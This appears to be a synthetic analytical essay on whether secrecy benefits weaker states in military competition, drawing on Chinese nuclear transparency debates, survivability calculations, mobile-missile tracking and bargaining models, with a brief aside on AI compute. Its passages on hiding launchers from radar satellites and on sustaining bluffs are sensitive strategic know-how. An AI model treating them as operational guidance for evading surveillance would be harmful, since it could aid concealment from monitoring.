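# Secrecy as a force multiplier for the weaker side in strategic competition

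## The argument that transparency favours the strong

An old argument in strategy holds that openness helps the stronger of two military rivals and harms the weaker, so the weaker side does well to keep its forces hidden. Specialists in arms control mostly regard openness as a way to prevent war, because a government that knows what forces its neighbour has is less likely to arm or attack out of mistaken fear. Much of the modern debate concerns China. In the mid-1990s the United States and several Asian governments began to ask Beijing for more information about its forces, and Beijing at first refused on the grounds that it was militarily weak, as Kiselycznyk and Saunders recount in *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (2010).

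Transparency means giving a rival credible information about the number, location, quality or use of one's capabilities. Kiselycznyk and Saunders define it by its purpose, which is to let other countries judge whether a state's forces fit its declared goals. Their definition includes the hope that transparency will reassure, but a rival that learns just as much may instead be tempted to take advantage. A force multiplier makes a force as effective as a larger one, as good radar or high ground does. The claim that secrecy is a force multiplier for the weaker side concerns only relative strength, so a weak democracy facing a strong dictatorship would have the same reasons to hide its capabilities.

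### The premises

The argument starts from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. It then proceeds in four steps.

1. Disclosure makes a weak force easier to destroy. A rival that knows how many missiles there are and where they stand can plan to hit them all, while a large force can lose many and still strike back.
2. Disclosure exposes bluffs. To bluff is to act as if one were stronger or more resolved than one is, so that the rival holds back, and a bluff lasts only as long as the rival cannot check it.
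3. Disclosure adds deterrence only for a side with strength to show.
4. Equal transparency therefore has unequal effects. Under the same rule the stronger side gains deterrence and gives up little, and the weaker side gives up its protection and gets nothing for it.

Each premise depends on a condition that may not hold. The danger of being found depends on targetability, which is how easily an attacker who has found a force can destroy it. Silence doesn't protect a force that the rival has already found by unilateral monitoring, meaning whatever a state can learn without the other's cooperation, from satellites, spies, intercepts or trade data. Bluffing can fail because, if everyone with something good to prove discloses it, onlookers come to read silence as weakness. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can expose a bluffer before any inspector enters the country.

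The premise about deterrence needs amending, because what a state gains by showing its forces depends on what its rival already believes. A weak state whose rival underrates it would deter better by revealing its forces, and a strong state whose rival overrates it would deter less well. So for bluffing and deterrence, the reason to hide forces is that a rival overrates them. Being weak is a reason to hide only to the extent that rivals tend to overrate weak states, and nothing guarantees that they do.

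### The statement in Beijing Review

Teng (2012), in *Strategic Transparency*, an essay for the state-run weekly Beijing Review, argued that a militarily strong country deters others by revealing its capabilities, while a weaker country becomes more vulnerable by exposing its limited resources. Teng Jianqun, a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, concluded that strong and weak countries should not be judged by the same standard, and that weak ones will naturally be wary when a powerful state asks them to open up.

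Teng applied this to nuclear weapons. China, he wrote, kept only a minimal deterrent, a force just large enough to make an attacker fear retaliation, and publishing its size and sites would "undoubtedly invalidate that deterrent". China instead offered openness about its intentions. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and Teng argued that this pledge makes the number and deployment of its bombs matter little. A rival might answer that it can count missiles but cannot verify intentions, which can also change. Openness about forces does not guarantee restraint either. The Diplomat's *Military transparency is overrated* (2014) pointed out that Russia was arguably more open than China about its military and still invaded Georgia and annexed Crimea.

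Teng illustrates this with the "empty fortress", a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, which he takes from a 1997 book by the American political scientists Andrew Nathan and Robert Ross. Zhuge Liang, prime minister of the kingdom of Shu, has nothing behind his walls, but he defeats a formidable enemy by making him believe that the fortress is full of traps and ambushes. Teng takes this to show that militarily weak countries can reach their goals by being opaque. The story is fiction, and it supports only the premise about bluffs. The enemy knows where the fortress is and misjudges what is inside, so the story has no bearing on a force that survives because nobody can find it.

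The empty fortress story also involves active deception, which not every defender of secrecy supports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003) describes a workshop paper in which Zhu Mingzhuan and Bo Yan argued that weaker states must rely on ambiguity to make stronger rivals doubtful. They defended silence, but held that a state which lies destroys its reputation and so damages its own interests.

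Strong states keep secrets too. Teng himself cites the F-117 stealth fighter, which the United States developed in secret as a trump card for war. Surprise helps any state with a new weapon, strong or weak. Whether transparency favours the strong therefore depends on the kind of information a state is hiding.

### What a state can hide

The number of weapons is the most familiar secret. China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and most other nuclear-armed states have not published theirs either, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) still estimated China's arsenal at 620 warheads in January 2026, according to Mahmud's *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (2026). Because rivals can estimate the number within a margin of error, keeping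 it secret protects a state much less than if they knew nothing about it.

An attacker can do little with an exact count of a state's forces unless it also knows where they are, and if it knows that, it may not need the count. A state can also hide the quality of its forces, meaning whether the weapons work and whether the troops can use them. The Diplomat's *Why Isn't China's Military More Transparent?* (2014) judged that the most likely reason for Chinese secrecy was that the forces were less capable than outsiders supposed, for instance because crews struggled with advanced equipment. Hiding that kind of weakness protects a military's reputation but does not protect its missiles from being hit.

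The last category is use, or what the forces are for, and Beijing has wanted to talk about it. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, it ranks transparency of intentions and policies as the most important kind and insists that any nuclear transparency be voluntary and fit national conditions. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, takes this as a refusal to say more about what the arsenal can do or where its parts are. Zhu and Bo had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2003, separating defence doctrine from technical and operational information.

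These distinctions also apply to artificial intelligence. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A rival might know how many chips a state has, for example, but not where they are, how good they are or what they are being used for. In a technology race, the laggard's compute shortfall is the extra compute it would need to match the leader.

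Agreements to limit missiles or AI also face a transparency–security trade-off, because the information a state gives to prove compliance can help a rival attack or outcompete that state.

### What a stronger rival might do, and Mastro's hypothesis

Simon Hansen, writing in The Strategist in 2014, warned that a rising power that reveals a weak but improving position could provoke a stronger state to undermine it. The stronger state might use coercive pressure short of force, such as sanctions, export controls or harder bargaining terms. Or it might attack, either pre-emptively, because it believes the other side is about to strike, or preventively, because it expects the other side to grow stronger later. People often confuse these two reasons.

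Evidence that a state is weak should reduce the fear that drives pre-emption, since a state that plainly cannot win is unlikely to be about to attack. But it may strengthen the temptation to launch a preventive attack, because the stronger side learns how large its advantage is today and can see that it will shrink. This risk is smaller for a weak state that expects to stay weak than for one that is catching up.

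The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro built a theory around states that are catching up. Her "vulnerability hypothesis", which she published in the journal *Asian Security* in 2016, starts from a puzzle. In theory, war becomes more likely when one side knows things that the other does not, so why would Beijing make that problem worse? Her answer is that rising powers are likely to reject military transparency because of their vulnerability, though conditions may arise in which they change course. She evaluated more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources and found four strands of reasoning that fit:

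- the United States is inherently dangerous, because it is a declining hegemon;
- transparency raises the risk of war while power is shifting from one state to another;
- transparency hands the opponent operational advantages;
- only the strong can use transparency to strengthen deterrence.

The last two strands restate premises that Teng also used. The two about decline and shifting power add change over time, which his comparison of strong and weak mostly leaves out. This makes the argument more plausible and harder to test. If the danger comes while a state is growing stronger, the state might stay secretive, or become more so, even as its forces grow fast.

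A hundred sources are good evidence that Chinese strategists reason this way, but poor evidence that they are right about American behaviour. The sources alone are also not enough to establish that this reasoning drives policy.

### The prediction

If a state keeps secrets because it is weak, it should become more open as it grows stronger. Chinese writers have accepted this. In *Understanding China's Military Transparency*, Zhou (2013) wrote that China would become more transparent as it grew more confident of its own strength and of other countries' good intentions.

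Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, reported that Chinese officials and experts who used to reject transparency because it favours the strong had begun to recommend it for the same reason, now that China was stronger. In January 2010 Beijing publicised a test interception of a ballistic missile and presented the publicity as an example of openness. That July, the newspaper *Global Times* ran an editorial about naval exercises in the East China Sea under the headline "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence".

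Kardon was cautious about how much this meant. At the parade of October 2009 the army showed 52 new weapons systems, and the defence ministry called the event a step towards transparency, but informed foreign observers were not convinced that the troops could use the equipment effectively in combat. A researcher at China's own National Defense University remarked that "parades are not actual war". Kardon suspected that pageantry might even deter better than honest disclosure if the forces disclosed were underwhelming. Chinese commentators also wanted openness for domestic purposes, to nurture patriotism and win public support for military budgets.

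Kiselycznyk and Saunders found a similar pattern using a more systematic measure. They scored China's six defence white papers from 1998 to 2008 in 19 categories, on a four-tier scale, and compared the latest with those of 13 other Asia-Pacific governments. Chinese transparency rose only modestly over a decade of double-digit growth in the official military budget.

The record since then is mixed. China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific in 2024 and a year later paraded land, sea and air nuclear weapons together for the first time, according to Zee News' *How many nuclear weapons China has compared to US and Russia*. It still does not publish how many warheads it has. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a highly secretive Chinese arms control tradition that formed when China was the weaker nuclear party and now faces new challenges as the arsenal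 grows.

The premises roughly predict display without disclosure from a state that is strong enough to impress others but not to feel safe. A state that simply enjoys military parades and dislikes scrutiny would behave the same way. Nobody has specified how strong China must become before the argument predicts openness. Zhou noted that Beijing's target date for military modernisation was the middle of the century. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokeswoman was still rejecting disarmament talks in October 2026, on the grounds that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the scale of the American and Russian ones. The prediction is a weak test of the argument if Beijing can keep postponing the date at which it counts as strong. SIPRI expects that China could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by the end of the decade,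 and continued silence after that would count against the argument much more heavily than silence does now.

### Weakness as an excuse

Sceptics think weakness is an excuse for secrecy that is really a habit. A contributor to ChinaFile traces the Communist Party's secrecy to its origins as a Leninist revolutionary organisation and to a belief that only the appearance of complete unanimity will discourage opposition from below. The Diplomat listed other possible causes that have little to do with American power, including that the army may already act largely on its own, with little interest in the party's reasons for openness, and that officers may fear scrutiny would expose corruption. Defenders of the secrecy also appeal to culture. Teng's essay invokes Confucius, Lao Zi and Sun Tzu, and Zhou calls keeping secrets part of Chinese culture. This weakens their case, because if culture were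 the main cause, growing stronger would do little to make China more open.

A state that hides information for protection should hide what would help an attacker and be relaxed about the rest, while one that hides it out of habit would withhold harmless information too. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found that the Chinese government often withholds or censors even fairly harmless military information, and that public debate inside China often relies on Western estimates because official figures are lacking. That looks like habit, since withholding a figure gives little protection once foreigners have published a good estimate of it, although an official figure would still show them how accurate their estimate was. But the Union of Concerned Scientists noted in 2003 that Chinese military magazines and television discussed the country's military weaknesses quite openly, which habitual secrecy would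 not have allowed.

Comparisons between countries provide limited evidence for or against the argument. Japan and South Korea published considerably more in their white papers than China did, even though South Korea is no stronger than China. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of strength, because Japan and South Korea are both democracies protected by an alliance with the United States. Better evidence would come from a state whose relative power changed while its institutions stayed the same, or from internal records in which officials with no audience to persuade weighed what they would lose from a particular disclosure.

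Establishing Beijing's motives would not settle whether its argument is correct, because officials can use a sound argument as an excuse or sincerely believe a bad one. Whether disclosure makes a small force easier to destroy depends on warhead numbers and the ability to find targets.

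## How hiding a small force keeps it from being destroyed

Chinese experts have traditionally shared Teng's premise that a small nuclear force needs more secrecy, according to the Beijing-based arms control specialist Li Bin (2015) in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*. A short calculation with hypothetical numbers shows when the premise would be true.

### Twenty missiles in two hundred shelters

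Suppose an attacker fires 40 warheads, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. The defender has 20 missiles, and the attacker knows where all of them are, so it aims two warheads at each. A missile survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. On average, 0.8 missiles survive, and there is a 44% chance that none do.

Suppose the defender scatters the same 20 missiles among 200 identical shelters, and the attacker cannot tell which ones are empty. The attacker's best plan is to fire one warhead at each of 40 shelters. On average, those shelters hold four missiles and the warheads destroy 3.2 of them, so 16.8 survive.

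A force of 1,000 missiles gains much less from hiding. Even if the attacker knows every site, 40 warheads destroy only 32 missiles on average. The last column of the table shows how many missiles at known sites would be needed to leave the same number of survivors after the same attack.

| Force | Survivors at known sites | Survivors when hidden | Share of the force that hiding saves | Equivalent force at known sites |
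|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles | 0.8 | 16.8 (among 200 shelters) | 80% | about 49 |
| 1,000 missiles | 968 | 996.8 (among 10,000 shelters) | about 3% | about 1,029 |

Hiding makes the small force as good as one nearly two and a half times its size, but hardly changes the large one. It saves more missiles in the large force (about 29, against 16 in the small one), but a state with 968 surviving missiles can retaliate without the extra 29.

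This asymmetry depends on the attack being the same size in both cases. If the attacker fired 2,000 warheads at the force of 1,000, hiding would save 80% of that force too. The benefit of hiding depends on the size of a force relative to the attack it might face. A weak state facing a strong one has few missiles and many warheads aimed at them. Secrecy increases the number of warheads needed to disarm the weak state, but it doesn't make that impossible. An attacker willing to use 400 warheads could put two on every shelter and bring the survivors back down to 0.8.

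Only the locations are secret in this example, so a state might be able to prove how many weapons it has without revealing where they are.

Secrecy matters more when the attacker's weapons are accurate. According to figures from the political scientist Keir Lieber, reported by the news service Inside Science, submarine-launched missiles now destroy a hardened target, such as a concrete bunker, 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% in 1985. If each warhead had a 10% chance of destroying its target, an average of 16.2 of the 20 missiles at known sites would survive, almost as many as survive with hiding when the chance is 80%, so hardening once provided much of the protection that now has to come from concealment.

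### Fighters who can aim and opponents who cannot

The shelter calculation covers a single strike. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) models a fight that continues until one side has nobody left, and in this model secrecy literally multiplies force. The paper adapts to irregular warfare the equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War for how quickly two armies destroy each other.

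In the guerrilla version, hidden fighters can see their opponents and aim at them, while the regular troops can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. If x is the number of regulars and y the number of guerrillas, the losses on each side are:

dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −bxy

Each guerrilla removes *a* regulars per unit of time. The guerrillas' losses depend both on how many regulars are firing and on how many guerrillas there are, because a shot into an area is more likely to hit someone if the area is crowded. The constant *b* measures how effective that blind fire is.

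Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives dy/dx = (b/a)x. Integrating from the starting numbers x₀ and y₀ gives:

y₀ − y = (b/2a)(x₀² − x²)

The two sides are evenly matched if both reach zero together. Setting x and y to zero gives the break-even condition:

y₀ = (b/2a)x₀²

With illustrative values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.00002, b/2a is 0.0001. Multiplying that by 1,000² gives 100, so 100 hidden fighters match 1,000 regulars. If both sides could aim, each at the rate of 0.1, the second equation would become dy/dt = −ax, the break-even condition would be y₀ = x₀, and the guerrillas would need 1,000 fighters, ten times as many as they need when hidden. If the 100 lost their cover before the first shot, the regulars would wipe them out and lose about five men.

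The multiplier shrinks as the opposing force grows, because the number of guerrillas needed to break even rises with the square of the number of regulars. Against 2,000 regulars the guerrillas need 400 fighters, so each is worth five regulars, but against 5,000 each is worth only two. Secrecy therefore helps least where the imbalance is greatest, which weakens the claim that it rescues the weak. The shrinking multiplier also explains why guerrillas prefer to ambush small detachments. Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could beat regulars who had more men and better weapons overall, but that the regulars could win by choosing the right weapons, countertactics and group sizes for each engagement.

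The model assumes that the guerrillas stay hidden while they shoot, which is hard to do, and the tenfold advantage comes from the values chosen for *a* and *b*. It shows that concealment can substitute for numbers, but not how often it does. A missile in a shelter is easier to keep hidden than a guerrilla because it can stay silent until launch.

### Doubt about the total number

A state that hides where its missiles are limits what an attacker can hit. If it also hides how many it has, the attacker can't know whether it has destroyed them all. Suppose an attacker is certain to destroy the 20 missiles it has found, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that a twenty-first exists. The attack then carries up to a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation, and more accurate warheads do nothing to reduce it. Destroying 20 missiles out of 21 would be a triumph in a conventional war, but in a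 nuclear war the remaining missile might destroy a city.

China relied on American doubt about the number of its long-range missiles at fixed sites to protect them, according to Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. The United States had an estimate but could not rule out errors in it. Li thought this protection was fading as American intelligence improved, and that without new missiles, the United States might eventually become confident that it had counted them all.

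The political scientist Devin Hagerty called this kind of doubt "first strike uncertainty" in his work on India and Pakistan. Wu Riqiang's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) treated it as the probability that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. This probability starts just above zero for a country that has tested one bomb. At 100% it becomes assured retaliation, meaning some weapons would survive a surprise attack and be used.

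Western strategists have disagreed about how much doubt is enough to deter an attacker. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said it took only 5% credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that an attacker would need to destroy very nearly 100% of the other side's weapons to be safe.

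Even a good estimate of an arsenal's size is of little use to an attacker who needs certainty. Wu estimated China's arsenal from its stock of nuclear material, about 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium per weapon, that was enough for 450 to 640 warheads, and after allowing for reserves he arrived at 200 to 300. The estimate was good enough to dismiss claims that China had thousands of weapons, but a margin of 100 warheads is far too wide for an attacker who must destroy them all. The margin for missiles and launchers may be narrower, since they are larger and harder to conceal than warheads.

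### How much doubt was enough for China

Wu studied when China's rivals began to believe that it could retaliate. In 1969, after fighting on the border, Soviet leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons against China. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier, but its few nuclear-capable bombers were slow and easy to shoot down, and its DF-2 missiles could not be kept fueled and depended on fixed facilities. Wu argues that neither Moscow nor Beijing believed China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that the prospect of an endless guerrilla war deterred the Soviet Union instead. American officials also doubted China's ability to retaliate. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, said that the United States had some ability to disarm China.

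By 1974 American intelligence analysts had changed their minds and credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union, citing concealment, mobility and hardening. The new element was the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 km. China had only about 25 of them, and each needed many service trucks and about four hours to prepare for launch. Wu called this a surprisingly low threshold for a credible capability.

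China's leaders did not share that confidence for another ten years. In the mid-1970s very few of their missile regiments could launch without technicians from outside the force. China kept this weakness secret. Foreign analysts could find evidence that it had deployed missiles but could not tell whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could. Wu argued that such a gap between actual and perceived strength keeps the peace, since each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate and holds back.

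The history is good evidence of how analysts judged a small hidden force, but weaker evidence that hiding it prevented an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack in 1969, when it thought China could not retaliate, or later, when it probably thought China could. Wu also had no internal Soviet estimates from the 1970s and relied on a 1994 article by a Russian officer.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation had been far from assured and remained so, and inferred that Beijing needs very little certainty to believe its deterrent works. The way Beijing kept its weapons supports this inference. It stored most warheads away from its missiles and kept the missiles off alert, which made accidents and unauthorised launches less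 likely but left the force more exposed to a surprise attack. A government that feared such an attack would probably have accepted a higher risk of accidents and unauthorised launches. But Beijing would also have behaved this way if it thought nobody wanted to attack it, in which case secrecy mattered less than Wu supposes.

### Why moving is not enough

A mobile launcher seems to solve the problem of known sites, because it can drive away before the warheads arrive. Li tested this with the DF-31, a road-mobile missile that can reach parts of the United States. He assumed that China had 20 launchers and that the United States, when it fired, knew where each one was. A missile from an American submarine 4,000 km away takes 14 minutes to arrive, so the attacker has to cover every stretch of road the launcher could reach in that time.

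At 40 km/h the launcher travels a little over 9 km. A circle of that radius contains about 45 km of road at China's average road density, and Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher anywhere along 5.75 km of road. Eight warheads are therefore enough, or 16 where the roads are so dense that the attacker has to cover the whole area. The number of warheads needed rises with the square of the launcher's speed.

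| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed at average road density | Warheads needed where roads are dense |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Destroying 20 launchers takes 320 warheads if each launcher requires 16, and 1,600 if each requires 80. The United States then had 1,632 warheads of that type on its submarines, as well as more powerful ones on submarines and on land. Li chose assumptions that favoured China, for example that the launchers would already be moving when the attack began, but he still concluded that China could not count on a single one surviving if the United States had found them all. Such an attack is the blind area fire used by Deitchman's regulars, and the United States had enough warheads for it to work.

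So the launchers have to stay hidden. Li proposed that China occasionally move a few missiles in peacetime, under cloud and without their warheads, and hide them at new sites. The plan works if the United States cannot follow a launcher from one hiding place to the next. To test this, he examined a planned Pentagon constellation of 21 radar satellites, since radar works through cloud and at night.

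Satellite radar that tracks moving vehicles has several blind spots. It cannot see a target almost directly below the satellite, and buildings, hills or trees hide the road when the satellite is low in the sky. Li estimated that the chance of seeing a launcher was less than one in four on a street beside three-storey buildings, and almost zero on a road lined with trees. The radar also detects only movement towards or away from it. A launcher driving across its line of sight disappears for between 36 and 100 seconds, long enough to cover a few hundred metres. If this happens at a busy junction, the operators may not know which vehicle to follow.

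China could also enclose the launcher in a flat-sided box that reflects radar away from the satellite. The number of satellites needed would rise from 21 to 50 if the box cut the launcher's radar reflection from 10 square metres to 2, and to 200 if it cut the reflection to 0.2. Li concluded that the planned system could not track Chinese missiles continuously and that the contest did not favour the United States.

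Li's conclusion that 200 satellites would be too expensive is now dated. SpaceX alone has since put several thousand communications satellites into low orbit. The comparison is loose because radar satellites need more power and cost more each, but the number of satellites required is less of an obstacle than it was. Li also considered only satellite surveillance. The United States could add spies, intercepted communications and drones, and if it lost track of a launcher, it would need to find it again only once before an attack. His geometric argument holds up better, because hills still block a satellite's view.

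Mobile forces are also more limited in where they can move and fire than they appear. Wu noted that Chinese launchers usually spent peacetime in garrisons or tunnels, where a surprise attack could destroy or trap them, and that they could fire only from sites that engineers had already surveyed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed any mobile launchers. Wu cautioned against expecting the same result in China, because American intelligence puts far more effort into watching Chinese missiles in peacetime than it put into watching Iraqi ones.

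This secrecy can deter rivals only if they know the missiles exist. Li and Wu describe a policy of showing what the force can do while hiding where it is. Li wanted China to demonstrate in peacetime that it could evade tracking, and Wu argued that a new nuclear state must show it can detonate a device and launch a missile, as well as build mobile missiles and hide them.

### Better sensors

Sensors help an attacker by ruling out places where a missile might be. The shelter example, with 20 hidden missiles and 40 warheads, shows this effect.

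| Shelters the attacker cannot rule out | Missiles surviving on average | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16.8 | practically zero |
| 100 | 13.6 | practically zero |
| 40 | 4.0 | about 1% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 44% |

An attacker that has ruled out 160 of the 180 empty shelters still has about a 99% chance of leaving at least one missile intact. Sensors must be very good before a disarming strike looks safe, but the last improvements make an enormous difference. Extra warheads can substitute for those improvements, since 80 warheads on 40 shelters also leave 0.8 missiles on average. Missile defences let the attacker manage with even less accurate sensors, because it can shoot down a few surviving missiles. The table assumes that the attacker learns about shelters one at a time, but a spy with a list of the occupied ones would expose the whole force at once.

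In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals from counterforce attacks, which target weapons rather than cities. A conference abstract with the same title attributes this to the computer revolution, which has made hardening less effective by improving weapons' accuracy and concealment less effective by transforming remote sensing. Lieber and Press concluded that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In 2006, they had claimed that the United States could destroy China's long-range nuclear force, but Wu objected that this assumed perfect American intelligence.

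The 2017 article drew several replies, including the exchange *New Era or New Error?* in the same journal (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2018) and a letter published by the American Physical Society. Its signatories accepted that many technologies were improving but wanted a comparison of hiders and seekers, since both would benefit. States could diversify the platforms that carry their weapons, jam sensor networks and attack satellites. The signatories also thought that Lieber and Press had given too little support for the claim that conventional weapons can destroy most nuclear targets.

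The objection is right that a new satellite does not prove concealment is failing, but a new decoy does not prove it is safe either. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as evolving together, so either side's lead may be temporary. In Li's examples, the weaker side has the cheaper task, because trees and a metal box defeat an expensive satellite. But it has to succeed every day, while the attacker can wait for a good moment. The cost advantage also applies to launchers that can move, which leaves open whether something as large and fixed as a data centre could hide.

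Wu (2019) expected China to keep up, and thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. Even false confidence in the sensors could do harm. Li warned that if American officials claimed they could track every Chinese missile, they might take more risks in a crisis, and Chinese leaders who believed them might start moving missiles with the warheads attached.

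China has come to depend less on hiding a handful of missiles. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its deployed arsenal to grow from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years. In 2022 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop wargames about a conflict over Taiwan. Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, reported its finding that a larger and more varied arsenal made Chinese retaliation more likely to survive. The results of two games depend heavily on what the designers and players assumed, but simple arithmetic also supports the finding. At Li's figure of 16 warheads per launcher, attacking about 100 launchers would use up all 1,632 submarine warheads he counted, even if the United States knew where each launcher was.

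## How hidden weakness lets a bluff work

A rival may leave alone a state with very few missiles, or with missiles that don't work, if it thinks that state might be strong. This protection depends entirely on what the rival believes, unlike scattering missiles among shelters, which helps only a state that has missiles.

### Why governments do not tell each other how strong they are

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war costs both sides. Suppose two states dispute $100 and fighting would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from war, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

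Two rational governments with the same information should agree about who would probably win a war. If they disagree, at least one of them has private information, for example about its training or war plans. Both could gain by sharing what they know, because they could then find a settlement they both prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them from doing so.

Fearon argues that each side wants a good settlement as well as a peaceful one. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win a concession, or hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Because of these incentives, claims that a state can make without risk or sacrifice are worthless. If a rival demanded less from states that called themselves strong, every state would call itself strong, and the rival would learn nothing. In Fearon's model, the rival therefore makes the same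 demand whatever it hears.

A signal is convincing only if sending it is burdensome enough that a weaker or less determined state might not do so. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that would be politically damaging to break. Words alone often fail to convince, even when they are true. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

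Secrecy can also hurt a state that is stronger than it looks. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms if Russia had known how good its army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and revealing the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. This secrecy helped cause the war, because Russia saw no need to make concessions.

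Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, pointed out that leaders have often found easy, credible ways to reveal what they can do. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. Such easy proof is a danger to a bluffer, because a weak state cannot provide the evidence that a strong one easily could.

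### A game of pressing and holding back

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to press a state, for instance by threatening sanctions unless it gives up some territory. The rival does not know whether the state is weak or strong. It gains 4 by pressing a weak state, loses 6 by pressing a strong one, and gets 0 by holding back. If *p* is the chance that the state is strong, the rival expects this from pressing:

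4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

The result is positive only if *p* is below 0.4, so the rival presses below that figure and holds back above it.

| Chance that the state is strong | Expected gain from pressing | If strength is secret | If strength is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | The rival holds back | The rival presses only a weak state |
| 0.3 | +1 | The rival presses | The rival presses only a weak state |

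At 0.5, secrecy fully protects a weak state, and disclosure ends that protection. At 0.3, the rival presses a weak state whether or not it discloses. It also presses a strong state that stays secret, though that state could have avoided this by proving its strength.

Secrecy protects a weak state when a rival can't tell it from a strong one. Suppose 100 states look the same from outside, and 50 are strong and 50 weak. The rival leaves them all alone because half the time it would pick a strong one. With these payoffs, it holds back as long as at least 40% of the states it can't tell apart are strong, so every two strong states protect up to three weak ones. If 20 of the strong states proved their strength, only 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%, would be strong, and the rival would press all 80.

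When a rival faces only one country, that country's reputation comes from the stronger versions of it that the rival cannot rule out. A government with five missiles is safe if its rival thinks it might well have 200. Secrecy creates this doubt only if the rival already has some reason to think 200 is possible, such as the country's industry, past tests or military budget.

The 0.4 threshold is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss, or 4/(4 + 6). If the loss from pressing a strong state were 36 instead of 6, as it might be if that state had nuclear weapons, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and even a small chance of strength would deter the rival. If the gain rose from 4 to 9, the threshold would rise to 0.6, and a reputation of 0.5 would no longer be enough. A bluff is therefore most likely to work when the rival's possible gain is small and its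 possible loss is large.

Modest evidence can destroy a bluff. Suppose the chance that a state is strong is 0.5, and its rival has a satellite that would spot a strong state's missiles half the time. A weak state has none to spot. If the satellite finds nothing, the chance that the state is strong falls to one in three, and the rival presses. A satellite that would spot the missiles slightly more than a third of the time would also be enough to make the rival press. Destroying missiles hidden among shelters takes far better information, so a state's hiding places can stay safe long after its bluff has failed.

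### When states choose how strong to be

In the pressing game, a state is simply weak or strong, but real governments choose how much to spend on weapons and may be able to hide that choice.

*Arms Races and Arms Control* (Kydd, 2000) models a dispute in which one state does not know how rich its rival is, and so cannot tell how long that rival could afford an arms race. *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt, 2018) sets out the steps. The state with the secret makes a demand, and the other accepts or refuses. Then both states arm, bargain again and decide whether to attack.

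A trusting rival accepts the first demand, so a poor state gets the same concession as a rich one. A sceptical rival refuses and waits to see what the other state builds. A rich state arms heavily enough to force a concession, while a poor one arms only enough to deter an attack and gains nothing. The arms race exposes the bluff, and both sides then know their relative strength, so they settle without fighting. Kydd concluded that arms races do not necessarily make war more likely, and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power.

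*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises Kydd's result as showing that states seen as weak tend to arm in private, whereas in Arlt's account the state's income is secret but its rival can see what it builds. This difference matters because the peaceful outcome depends on weapons being visible before the last round of bargaining.

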